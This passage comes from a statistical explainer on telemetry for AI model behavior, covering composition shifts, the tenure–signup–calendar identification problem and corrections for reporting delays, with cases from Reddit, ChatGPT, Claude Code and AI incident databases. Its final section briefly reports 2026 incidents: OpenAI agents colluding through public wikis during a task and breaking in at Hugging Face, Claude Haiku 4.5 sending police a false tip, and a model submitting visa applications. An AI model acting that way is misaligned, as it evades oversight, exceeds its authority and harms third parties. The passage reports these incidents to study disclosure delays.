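
The positive correlations are harder to interpret. The correlation for mental health was +0.92, which would fit the idea that users are drawn to disempowering conversations. But its share and its rate both rose over the same 14 months, and any two rising series correlate strongly, whatever makes them rise. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot rule out other explanations.

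### Who leaves a rating

Checking within domains cannot correct for a change in who gives feedback. For example, users may have complained less about plain mistakes as models improved. The monthly thumbs-up figures from Sharma and colleagues allow a rough test of this. If complaints about mistakes became rarer and nothing else changed, the rate of disempowerment potential would rise in proportion to the share of ratings that were thumbs up.

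That share rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 80.8% in March 2025, enough to lift a rate of 4.0% to 4.4%. Between May and July 2025, around the time of the sharpest rise in disempowerment potential, it rose only from 81.5% to 83.7%, enough to lift a rate of 4.0% to 4.1%. Fewer complaints may therefore have contributed to a slow rise over the winter, but they are a poor explanation for the sharp rise around June.

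Other changes in who gives feedback would not show up in this test. If satisfied programmers stopped clicking thumbs up and satisfied people with relationship problems started, the thumbs-up share would stay the same. Disempowering conversations were also more likely than average to get a thumbs up, so a campaign encouraging happy users to leave ratings could raise the share of such conversations in the sample.

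COVID-19 data have a similar problem, because fatality rates cover only people who tested positive. On the Diamond Princess, a quarantined cruise ship, doctors ran 3,063 tests on the 3,711 passengers and crew, and about half of the 619 cases they detected had no symptoms. Among detected cases aged 70 to 79, 1.3% died, compared with 8.0% in China. The ship had only three deaths in that age group, but much of the gap probably reflects the mild cases that wider testing found. Standardizing by age does not remove this gap, because it arises within age groups. Similarly, comparing conversations within a domain does not correct for a change in which conversations users choose to rate.

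### Who the users are within a domain

The users within a domain may also have changed. Suppose that 10% of people who ask about relationships are in acute distress, and that the classifier flags 35% of their conversations and 5% of everyone else's. The rate for relationships is then 8%. If the distressed share doubles to 20%, the rate within the domain rises to 11% even though the model has not changed.

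Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that people's lives simply became harder over the year. Their other explanations include a greater willingness to disclose troubles, which would also change ordinary conversations, and a change in who leaves ratings, which might affect only the sample.

Repeated samples of ordinary traffic would remove selection into feedback. The December 2025 sample of 1.5 million conversations did not depend on ratings, and a company could draw a similar sample every few months and apply the same classifiers. Separating changes in users from changes in the model would still require another step, such as replaying the same prompts on the old and new models.

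### How fast prompts change

Evidence from another service suggests that large composition shifts are normal. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access in return for sharing their data. The paper divides the opening prompts of 479,000 English conversations into twelve consecutive periods with equal numbers of prompts.

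They compared sets of prompts with MAUVE, which measures how much two collections of text overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more overlap. Random samples scored 0.96. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and the overlap shrank as the time between them grew. Prompts from different groups of users, defined by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, averaged 0.61. Prompts from different places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo, averaged only 0.05. Language may explain part of that low score, since one of the Paris examples is in French even though the study was meant to cover only English.

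The study also reports large "performance drops", which show the benefit of training on matching data rather than drift in a deployed model. For the comparison over time, Seegmiller and Preum trained one model on older prompts and another on prompts up to and including the test period, and GPT-4o judged which answered new prompts better. The model trained on older prompts lost 44% of the comparisons, won 37% and tied 16%. For the comparison between user groups, a model trained on one group's prompts was compared with a model trained on a second group's prompts. On the second group's prompts, the first model lost 87% of the time.

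The two loss rates are not directly comparable either. In the comparison over time, both models learned partly from the same early periods, while in the comparison between user groups they learned from different people's prompts. This difference in training data may explain why the loss rate was twice as high between groups, even though the prompts differed slightly less as measured by MAUVE.

Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of contrasting prompts. The later prompts tended to be longer and to include more instructions about format, and heavy users often repeated a template. Because they chose pairs with strong contrasts, the sample cannot show how common these changes were. But standardizing by topic can miss such changes, since a writing request from 2024 may be a different kind of input from one made a year earlier, even if both have the same label.

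### Unmeasured groups and empty cells

Standardization adjusts only for the groups an analyst has defined. Subdividing them by language, prompt length or account type makes each group more uniform. Tenure could also be used, but it needs separate treatment because it is tied to signup date and calendar date. No list of factors is certain to be complete, and an unmeasured factor can reverse a conclusion.

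*Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) illustrates this with COVID-19 patients aged 60 or over in Italy and China. It describes an argument for using the overall comparison, in which Italy did worse. It then argues that if the data have an unobserved common cause with only two possible values, the comparison by age is the right one, and China did worse. Both arguments use the same fatality figures, so the choice between them depends on what the analyst assumes about the unobserved cause.

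Finer groups also contain fewer conversations. If the latest month's sample contained only 50 personal conversations, the standard error of their 6% rate would be 3.4 percentage points. With a weight of 10%, this group alone would give the standardized rate a standard error of 0.34 points, more than the 0.31-point improvement in the example.

Some groups have too little data to compare, or none. Seegmiller and Preum planned nine user groups, but too few late arrivals sent few prompts, so they dropped that group. A new product creates a similar problem in telemetry. If a company launches a voice companion in July, there is no June rate to compare it with. Merging it with other personal conversations would make its launch look like a change in the model's behavior. Analysts can avoid this by leaving the companion out of the comparison between June and July and reporting its flags separately.

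### Choosing the reference mix

In the opening example, the model improved by the same proportion in both groups, so the overall rate would fall by a quarter under any reference mix. The choice of mix matters more when the groups move in opposite directions. In the next table, an update raises the coding rate from 0.5% to 1.0% but lowers the personal rate from 8% to 6%.

| Personal share in the reference mix | Before the update | After the update |
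|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 2.75% | 2.5% |

The update looks harmful, neutral or beneficial depending on the mix chosen. Kitagawa's averages use the midpoint between the two months' mixes, which is also a choice. If the personal share had gone from 10% to 20%, the behavior part would be +0.13 points, a slight deterioration that describes neither group. In such a case, the rates for each group are more informative than any summary.

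One common solution is to pool all the data and use the combined mix as the reference. Green, Peer and colleagues (2020) did this with COVID-19 cases from seven countries in *The confounded crude case-fatality rates for COVID-19 hide more than they reveal*. Overall fatality ranged from 0.82% to 14.2%, but the rates within age groups varied much less. Pooling suits a single comparison, but in a monthly series every new month changes the pooled mix and therefore revises all the earlier figures. A fixed base period avoids this, provided the company chooses it before seeing the results.

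The best reference population for a decision is the one it will affect. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the example of Spain choosing between the Italian and Chinese approaches to the pandemic, where the relevant age mix would be Spain's own. Similarly, a school deciding whether to accept a model update should weight the rates by what its students ask, not by the developer's worldwide traffic.

### Traits that the model itself influences

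A model can also change its own mix of conversations. If an update makes a chatbot warmer, people may bring it more personal problems, which could double the personal share. Standardization would then remove part of the update's effect. This is appropriate for measuring drift, which requires a fixed mix. But an estimate of whether releasing the update increased the number of harmful conversations should include the additional personal conversations.

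Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat age in the same way, as one of the paths through which a country affects fatality. They compare it with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 44% of male and 35% of female applicants were admitted. Women had mostly applied to departments that admitted a smaller share of applicants, and within departments there was a small bias in their favor. Comparing applicants within each department shows whether departments treated women and men equally, but not why women and men applied to different departments.

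Adjusting for user traits is riskiest when the analyst infers them from the conversation itself. For example, adjusting for vulnerability, which rose strongly in the data of Sharma and colleagues, could hide some of the harm a model has done. A model that agrees with everything a user suspects may draw out more confessions of distress, and the classifier would then record that user as more vulnerable. Comparing only users with the same recorded vulnerability would leave out this effect. Traits recorded before the conversation began, such as account type or the user's earlier topics, are safer, although a previous version of the model may have influenced those as well. The wording of the user's first message is safer than anything written after the model's first reply.

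## Separating tenure, signup date and calendar date

Adjusting for tenure is harder than adjusting for topic, because an account's signup date and tenure together determine the calendar date:

calendar date = signup date + tenure.

A rate can depend on tenure, signup date and calendar date. Users may behave differently as they gain experience, people who signed up in spring may differ from those who signed up in autumn, and a new model can affect everyone on the same day. Demographers call the task of separating these effects the age–period–cohort problem, with tenure as age, calendar date as period and signup date as cohort.

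The following invented table gives the share of conversations flagged in three signup cohorts.

| Signed up | July | October | Following January |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.6% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| April | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| July | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

One formula that fits every cell starts at 1% and adds 0.1 points per month of tenure. On this reading, the model never changes and users become riskier with experience. Another formula starts at 1%, adds 0.1 points for each calendar month since January, and subtracts 0.1 points for each month after January that the cohort signed up. On this reading, the model gets worse over time and each new cohort is safer than the last. For the April cohort in October, the first formula gives 1 + 0.6 and the second gives 1 + 0.9 − 0.3, which both equal 1.6%. The formulas always agree because tenure is the calendar date minus the signup date, so collecting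 more accounts cannot show which one is right.

Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, give the general rule. Let α be the trend per month of tenure, π the trend per calendar month and γ the trend per month of later signup. An analyst can add any number to α and γ and subtract it from π without changing a single predicted rate. The data determine only certain combinations:

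| Comparison | Trend it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One cohort followed over time | α + π | +0.1 |
| Successive cohorts at the same tenure | γ + π | 0 |
| Later against earlier cohorts on the same date | γ − α | −0.1 |

Comparing cohorts at equal tenure corrects for unfinished histories, but it still mixes the calendar trend with differences between cohorts. In the example, the difference between cohorts at equal tenure is zero either if the model stayed the same or if it got worse while newcomers became safer.

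Researchers have often gotten an answer by assuming that two neighboring groups have the same rate. In the example, if accounts one and two months old are assumed to be equally risky, the tenure trend is zero and the model attributes the whole rise to calendar date. If two successive cohorts are assumed to be alike instead, the model attributes the rise to tenure. Both versions fit perfectly, so fit cannot show which assumption is right. Leaving one of the three variables out of the model has the same effect as setting its trend to zero.

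### Breaks and bounds

Only the straight-line trends in tenure, signup date and calendar date are ambiguous. The data can estimate the nonlinear part of each effect, which *APC curvature plots* (2019) calls curvature. Suppose a model released in October adds 0.5 points to every account's rate. The January cohort then jumps at nine months of tenure, the April cohort at six and the July cohort at three. If the cause were instead the end of a three-month free trial, every cohort would jump at three months of tenure, each on a different date.

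A change in the trend works similarly. If every cohort's rate starts rising by 0.3 points a month in October instead of 0.1, the additional 0.2 is a calendar effect, but the original 0.1 remains ambiguous. An abrupt change is therefore far easier to detect in usage records than slow, steady drift. Even an abrupt change may not come from the model, because a new classifier installed on the same day would produce the same pattern.

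Fosse and Winship's solution is to set limits on one trend and calculate the resulting limits on the others. In the example, α = 0.1 − π and γ = −π. The table shows the possible trends, in points per month, under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Calendar | Tenure | Signup date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any value | any value | any value |
| Neither the tenure trend nor the calendar trend is negative | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0 |
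| The same, and the calendar effect never falls in any month | 0.04 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.06 | −0.1 to −0.04 |
| Other evidence puts the calendar trend within 0.02 of zero | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.08 to 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.02 |

The third row covers a case where every cohort's rate rose by 0.04 points less than usual in one month. If the calendar effect never falls, it must usually rise by at least 0.04 points a month, or it would have fallen in that month. The evidence for the last row might come from a fixed test, which runs the same prompts against the model repeatedly. Such a test covers only the model, so the analyst must also assume that nothing else about the calendar date, such as the news or the season, affected the rate.

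Another approach is to measure the variables through which one of the three time scales affects the outcome. Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017) examine this method in *An assessment and extension of the mechanism-based approach to the identification*. The method requires a complete set of these variables. For instance, if tenure affected flags only through the length of users' prompts and the features they use, a company could measure both, but it could rarely be sure that no other variables were involved.

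### Comment length on Reddit

*Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) reports a real case where the overall trend and the trend within cohorts point in opposite directions. It analyzes 1.17 billion Reddit comments from October 2007 to December 2014, grouping users by the year of their first post. The table gives average comment length, apparently in characters.

| Year | 2008 cohort | 2010 cohort | 2012 cohort | All users |
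|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 198 | | | 204 |
| 2010 | 204 | 184 | | 193 |
| 2012 | 221 | 197 | 167 | 178 |
| 2014 | 229 | 204 | 172 | 176 |

Average comment length fell by 14% in six years across all users, while it rose by 16% in the 2008 cohort. Later cohorts wrote shorter comments and were much larger, so they lowered the overall average.

Barbosa and colleagues conclude that people do not write less the longer they stay, and that people who write less joined in larger numbers. They also treat a sitewide shift toward shorter comments as a misreading of the overall average, but their data cannot rule it out. The 2008 cohort's comments grew by about 5 characters a year, while first-year averages fell by about 7 a year, from 198 for the 2008 cohort to 164 for the 2013 cohort. If nothing changed sitewide, tenure added 5 characters a year and each cohort started 7 lower than the one before.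 The same figures also fit a site where the cohorts were alike, comments shortened by 7 characters a year across the site, and tenure added 12. Later in the paper, Barbosa and colleagues suggest that newcomers may copy the style they find on the site.

Dropout does not explain the longer comments. Within each cohort, people who wrote long comments tended to leave sooner, which should have lowered the average. Comment length also rose regardless of how long users stayed.

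The average number of posts per user rises with tenure because less active users leave, not because people post more as they gain experience. When Barbosa and colleagues divided each cohort by how long its members stayed, they found that those who stayed longest had posted more from the start and did not increase their activity later.

### Messages per ChatGPT user

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenAI's consumer accounts from November 2022 to July 2025. Its charts include daily messages per user by signup date. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (Orland, 2025) reports that established users' activity rose in two bursts. The first lasted from about September to December 2024, around the release of the models o1-preview and o1-mini, and the second from April to June 2025, around the release of o3 and o4-mini. Activity was largely flat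 between the bursts and after June.

This pattern suggests a calendar effect rather than a difference between cohorts, because people with different tenures became more active in the same months. A steady trend in tenure or signup date cannot produce such bursts. The total rise over the year is harder to interpret because it measures α + π. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* attributes the growth within cohorts to improved models and the discovery of new uses. Model improvement is a calendar effect and discovering new uses is largely a tenure effect, and we cannot tell from the curves alone how much each contributed.

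The flat months are also ambiguous, since users may have kept finding new uses while the summer holidays reduced their activity. Orland reports that 46% of users who gave their age were between 18 and 25, so the school year could matter. It might have contributed to the bursts too, although activity was also flat from January to March, when most students had classes.

Dropout can add a false upward trend, as it did on Reddit. Suppose half of a cohort sends two messages a day and half sends eight, an average of five. A year later, 30% of the light users and 80% of the heavy users remain, and nobody has changed their habits. The average among active users is now 6.4, a rise of 27%. If the average includes everyone who signed up, it falls to 3.5. Dropout could not have caused the bursts, however, unless many light users in every cohort had left at the same time.

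OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents a similar rise as an effect of tenure. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start. The analysis covers accounts created between October 15, 2025 and May 1, 2026, with activity through May 31. Only accounts created by the end of November could have reached six months, so the figure compares their use in autumn with their use in April and May. The 50% therefore includes the effect of anything that made ChatGPT more useful to everyone over the winter.

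Data from business accounts suggest that such a change may have occurred. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured the number of tokens (words or word fragments) that ChatGPT Enterprise produced. They found that usage accelerated in early 2026 among organizations that had adopted the product at different times, and they attribute this to developments affecting customers broadly. Consumers use a different version of the product, but improvements to the models could have reached both groups.

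The same paper separates growth among existing customers from growth through new ones. Between June 2025 and March 2026, total output grew about sevenfold, while output for organizations that had adopted by June grew about fourfold. If June's output is 1, the total rose by about 6 and existing customers' output by about 3, so existing customers account for about half the growth. Their growth could come from more employees using the product or from models writing longer answers, rather than from each person asking for more.

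OpenAI also reports that consumers had tried twice as many kinds of task after six months. This count is cumulative, so it cannot fall, and it would rise even for a user who chose tasks at random in the same proportions every month.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) provides a check from outside OpenAI. Average ChatGPT sessions across all households in its sample tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. The share of households using ChatGPT grew about 2.3-fold, while average sessions among those households grew by only about 30%. That 30% combines new and established users, so it doesn't show whether anyone's use changed. The breakdowns on OpenAI's *Signals individual data* page (2026) include topic, region and age but not signup date, which outsiders would need to repeat the cohort analysis.

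### How long Claude Code works alone

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic reports that the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, the length exceeded by one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. After mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell slightly, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

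Growth in the user base could produce such a decline by itself. Suppose 0.1% of turns last more than 45 minutes, and newcomers then double the number of turns without adding any that long. Only 0.05% of all turns now last more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile falls to what used to be the 99.8th, although no established user has changed.

The earlier rise could also come from a change in the mix of users and projects. If 1% of heavy users' turns last more than 45 minutes and nobody else's do, raising heavy users' share of turns from 5% to 10% doubles the share of long turns. Anthropic suggests that the decline may partly reflect people returning from hobby projects to work after the holidays. If so, hobby projects may also have inflated the peak in early January.

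Anthropic argues that better models don't fully explain the rise, because it was smooth across model releases. A sudden effect would have been identifiable, so the lack of jumps is evidence against one. But improvements in models may spread gradually as users switch to them and learn what they can do. A smooth rise also fits a tenure trend, a calendar trend or a change in who signs up. Anthropic's suggested explanations include growing trust among heavy users, which is a tenure effect, and daily improvements to the product, which are a calendar effect.

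Anthropic also measured users' experience directly, by number of sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Both comparisons include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025.

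This restriction lets Anthropic count each person's sessions from the first one, as in the new-user design, and prevents the earliest adopters of Claude Code from dominating the experienced end of the curve. It also limits differences between cohorts because all signups fall within five months, though the user base changed quickly even in that time.

The restriction does not make people with 10 and 750 sessions comparable. Anthropic published the study 152 days after September 19, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Suppose one newcomer in six is a heavy user who approves automatically in 45% of sessions, while the others do so in 15%. The average among newcomers is then 20%. If only heavy users reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 45%, even though nobody's behavior has changed. People who disliked giving Claude Code more freedom may also have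 stopped using it.

Counting experience in sessions breaks the exact link between tenure and the two dates, because people with the same signup date accumulate sessions at different speeds. In principle, an analyst could then estimate separate trends for experience and calendar date, but they would be comparing fast and slow users, who probably differ in other ways. Experience also still depends partly on calendar date. Nobody could reach 750 sessions in the first weeks after September 19, so the most experienced users were more likely to have newer models.

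Some learning is nevertheless likely. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so people who now approve automatically must have changed that setting. Anthropic suggests that this change may partly explain the rise in interruptions, because someone who approves each step has less reason to interrupt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Measuring interruptions separately in sessions with and without automatic approval, at similar task difficulty, would help distinguish these explanations.

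### Following users or drawing new samples

A panel follows the same users over time, while a repeated cross-section takes a new sample of activity in each period. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) uses both to study Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot. Its panel followed 11,905 people who first appeared between April and September 2024 after at least three months without a conversation, and its cross-section sampled about 1,000 conversations a day. In the daily samples, the share of simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49%, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%.

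Individual users changed much less than the daily samples did. The complexity of their messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6% to 10%, about a third of the change in the daily samples. Some trends went in opposite directions, such as messages per conversation, which rose in the daily samples but fell among moderately active users in the panel. The most active users differed from others even in their earliest conversations, as the most active Reddit users did. This makes the explanation based on heavy users more plausible for Claude Code.

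Part of the threefold gap may come from the method. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters, so someone active for only a month had only a month to change, while the daily samples covered six months. But they also found that people who started later already behaved differently when they began, in the direction of the overall trend. Because individual habits hardly moved, α + π was close to zero. A change in who was joining is the simpler explanation, since a calendar trend could explain the difference between early and late starters only if growing experience had pushed users in the opposite direction by almost the same amount.

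Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to a repeated cross-section. It analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, fewer than two sessions per person on average. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. People may have needed less debugging as Claude improved, they may have moved on to other work, or newcomers may have brought different tasks. When Anthropic studies expertise, it compares sessions within the same month, which removes the calendar trend from the expertise comparison but cannot explain the shift in tasks.

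A panel compares each person with their own past, which removes fixed differences between people, but tenure and calendar date still advance together. It also loses people who leave, and without new recruits it becomes less representative of current users. Following people also requires reliable identities. The WildChat collection identifies users only by hashed IP addresses, and Hicke and Tomlinson treat its individual histories with caution because one person can have several addresses and several people can share one.

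## Events that have happened but are not yet reported

Events often enter the records long after they happen, because users complain weeks later, reviewers work through backlogs, and companies are slow to discover incidents. The comparisons by tenure, signup date and calendar date did not account for this delay. Right truncation occurs when events enter the data only once someone has reported them, so recent events that are still unreported are missing.

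An unreported incident has no row in the data, unlike a right-censored account, whose row might show nine weeks of use and no flag. The analyst therefore cannot put the incident in a risk set and doesn't know how many such incidents there are.

Suppose a model that never changes causes exactly 100 incidents a month. Of these, 40% are in the database by the end of that month, 70% a month later, 90% after two months and all after three. A chart of incidents by the month they occurred will then always show 100, 90, 70 and 40 for the last four months, as if the model had just become much safer. A month later, the 90, 70 and 40 will have risen to 100, 90 and 70, and the newest month will show 40.

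### The reporting triangle

A reporting triangle sorts events by the month they happened and how long they took to be reported. In this example the delays are the same, but the true number of events grows by 20% a month. The analyst reads the records at the end of July.

| Month of event | Same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Reported so far | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
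| April | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| May | 48 | 36 | 24 | | 108 | 120 |
| June | 58 | 43 | | | 101 | 144 |
| July | 69 | | | | 69 | 173 |

Events rose by 73% between April and July, but the records show a fall of 31%.

Some analysts avoid the empty cells by counting each event in the month its report arrived. July then gets 69 + 43 + 24 + 10 = 146 events. This count never needs revision, but it combines events from four months. It also spikes when a company discloses a batch of old incidents at once.

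### Estimating the share reported so far

If the analyst knew that 40% of events are reported in the month they happen, they could recover July's true count by dividing 69 by 0.4. But they have to estimate the delays from the same incomplete data. Of the 378 events reported so far, 215 (57%) were reported in the month they happened. This share is too high because the slow reports of events in May, June and July are still missing. For the same reason, the average delay appears to be 0.6 months, while the true average is 1.0.

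The solution is to start from the longest delay and work backward. The reverse-time hazard, g(d), is the share of events reported within d months that took exactly d months:

g(d) = events with delay d ÷ events with delay d or less.

The calculation for each delay uses only months old enough for that delay to have been observed. The share reported within each delay, F(d), then follows from

F(d − 1) = F(d) × (1 − g(d)).

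| Delay d | Months used | g(d) | Share reported within d months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | April | 10/100 = 10% | 100% |
| 2 | April, May | 44/198 = 22% | 90% |
| 1 | April to June | 109/255 = 43% | 70% |
| 0 | | | 40% |

Dividing each month's count by the share of its events reported so far gives estimated totals of 108/0.9 = 120 for May, 101/0.7 = 144 for June and 69/0.4 = 173 for July. This is the delayed-entry correction for left truncation, applied with time running backward. June's events enter the calculation only at a delay of one month because longer delays could not yet have been observed. Insurers use an equivalent method, the chain ladder, to estimate claims that customers haven't yet filed.

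The 100% in the first row is an assumption. If a tenth of all events take longer than three months to surface, the triangle omits them and every estimate is 10% too low. The trend would still be correct if that fraction stayed constant. The triangle also omits events that nobody ever reports, so the method estimates how many events will eventually be recorded, which may be far fewer than the number that happened.

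### Nowcasts with uncertainty

A nowcast, such as the estimate of 173 events for July, is uncertain even if the delays are known exactly. If each event has an independent 40% chance of being reported in the same month, 69 reports are compatible with roughly 140 to 205 events. With small numbers, the range is much wider relative to the estimate. Four reports give an estimate of ten events, but anything from 4 to 19 is plausible. If there are no reports yet, dividing by 0.4 gives an estimate of zero, even though events may have happened.

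A Bayesian nowcast models every cell of the triangle, including the empty ones:

n(t, d) ~ Poisson(λ(t) × p(d)).

Here n(t, d) is the number of events from month t reported with delay d, λ(t) is the expected number of events in that month, and p(d) is the share reported with that delay. The analyst assumes that λ usually changes only moderately from month to month, for instance by modeling its logarithm as a random walk, and gives p a prior distribution based on earlier experience. The analyst then uses the model to simulate the empty cells many times, which gives a range for each month.

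A nowcast based on the past rate of events can estimate unreported events even when no reports have arrived. If past months suggest five events a month, and 60% of events take more than a month to appear, the estimate is three unreported events. But relying on the past rate also slows the detection of real change. If a new safeguard stops all events on July 1, the nowcast will at first still include unreported July events that never happened.

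### AIDS, cancer and online advertising

Epidemiologists developed these corrections partly because of AIDS. American doctors and health departments often reported a case months after diagnosis, so the newest counts were always too low. A projection fitted to those counts would have extended a false slowdown caused by the reporting delay. Brookmeyer and Damiano (1989) therefore accounted for the delay in *Statistical methods for short-term projections of AIDS incidence*.

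In cancer registries, even a small shortfall in reported cases can reverse a trend. Clegg, Feuer and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of reporting delay and reporting error on cancer incidence rates and trends*, studied nine American registries that published their first counts after a standard two-year wait. Those counts included 88% to 97% of the eventual cases, and reaching 99% took 4 to 17 years, depending on the cancer.

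The uncorrected melanoma rate among white men appeared to fall by 4.2% a year after 1996, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a rise. After correction, the rate had been rising by 4.1% a year since 1981. For breast and lung cancer in white women, only the corrected rates showed statistically significant increases. Cancer rates change by only a few percent a year, so a final-year count that is missing 12% of cases can outweigh several years of growth.

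The same problem arose in production machine learning with online advertising. *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) predicted which ad clicks would lead to a purchase, which could happen up to a month later. A system that treats every recent click without a purchase as a failure will underestimate the purchase rate of new campaigns. Chapelle fitted one model for whether a purchase would happen and another for how long it would take, so an hour-old click without a purchase was only weak evidence of failure.

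Advertisers record every click, so they can treat a click that hasn't yet led to a purchase as right-censored. An AI company is in the same position when it logs every conversation and reviewers label some of them later. But the maintainers of an outside database that receives only incident reports don't know how many conversations are still to be reported.

### A public-health model of AI incidents

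*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrected for reporting delays in the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection based largely on press coverage. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. The paper studied 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, from July 2014 to February 2025, and 296 involving deepfakes, from March 2017 to September 2025.

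The analysis raised recent counts to allow for late reports, divided them by a measure of how widely the technology was used, and then adjusted for media attention where that seemed necessary. The aim was to assign each month to one of six phases, from no known incidents through rapid expansion to rare incidents under effective controls.

For vehicles, the paper fitted a log-normal curve to the delays between incident and report. If the delays are in days, the fitted parameters imply a median of 17 days with a very long tail, and the observed mean was 170 days. The paper corrected only the last six months of data, because 95% of the observed delays were shorter than that. But the fitted curve implies that only about 82% of incidents are reported within six months, so somewhat older months may also be incomplete.

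Deepfake incidents surfaced faster: after 2021, the median delay was one day, the mean was 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents appeared within four months. Abraham and colleagues corrected the counts for the last four months, multiplying the newest month's count by at most five. This cap is too low if less than a fifth of incidents are reported in the first month. Delays measured only on incidents already in the database also tend to be too short, as with the 57% in the triangle. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a longer tail would leave recent months undercounted. They call the problem right-censoring, but in the terms used here it is right truncation, because unreported incidents are absent from the database.

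Multiplication also cannot help in months without any reports, which made up 57% of the months in the vehicle data.

#### Vehicles compared with mandatory records

Companies testing autonomous vehicles in California must report every collision within ten days, so the official records provide a rare check on the incident database. Abraham and colleagues compared the two for the period from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the official records had up to 22 collisions.

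The incident database and the collision data were weakly correlated (0.12). Shifting the database by two months to allow for slow press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. Reporting delay therefore explains little of the disagreement, and even a perfect correction for it would leave the database a poor guide to collisions.

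For example, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the average number of incidents in the incident database rose after the suspension because of press coverage.

Abraham and colleagues measured vehicle use by autonomous miles driven in California, data available only from December 2020 to November 2024. The database recorded 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, which they take as a sign that the incident counts reflected more driving rather than rising risk. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the incidents came from several places while the miles came only from California.

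#### Deepfakes and the choice of denominator

Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so the paper used the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools, measured by their stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months. The paper then used a regression to compare the number of incidents with this weighted count and with worldwide Google searches for "deepfake".

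The number of incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted series shifted upward in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues link the shift to the release of easy face-swapping tools such as Roop. In their own list of tools, however, they describe Roop as having a "2023 viral explosion", too late to explain a change in March 2022. The date of the shift also fell between September 2021 and February 2022 when they tested different half-lives for the stars. The data are better evidence of a lasting increase around that time than of a particular cause.

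Late reports affect the end of the series most. When the data are divided more finely, the adjusted series declines from February to September 2025. Incidents averaged 13.2 a month in that period, the highest average in the dataset, but the index of tools had grown so much that the adjusted series returned to about its historical mean. Four of those eight months needed correction for late reports, so the steepness of the decline depends partly on the assumed delays. The longer 43-month period is less sensitive to those assumptions because the same four months make up less than a tenth of it.

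Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models should inform a panel of experts, who would decide which phase a type of incident has reached. They illustrate this by using incident reports alone to identify turning points such as Cruise's arrival and departure. The reports do contain useful clues, but Abraham and colleagues already knew the history. A stronger test would give the reports to experts who did not know the official collision figures.

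### Delays in 2026

Several incidents from 2026 have dates precise enough to show how long events can go unreported. In one, AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used public wikis to share answers during a timed web research task. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first test edits to May 11 and the last activity to July 1 and 2. The researchers who discovered about 18,000 of the agents' posts published them on September 4 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. By then, the first edits had gone unreported for 116 days and the last for 64.

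OpenAI probably knew much earlier. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), visits from OpenAI's network appeared on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, explaining that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question. It handled its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. A single distribution of disclosure delays would therefore be wrong for both the incidents OpenAI treated as research questions and those it treated as security incidents.

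Most of the delay can also come before anyone at the company knows about the event. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and that Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The public learned of it on October 9 from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic's discovery came 72 days into the 83 days between the tip and publication.

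On the same day, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 in August.

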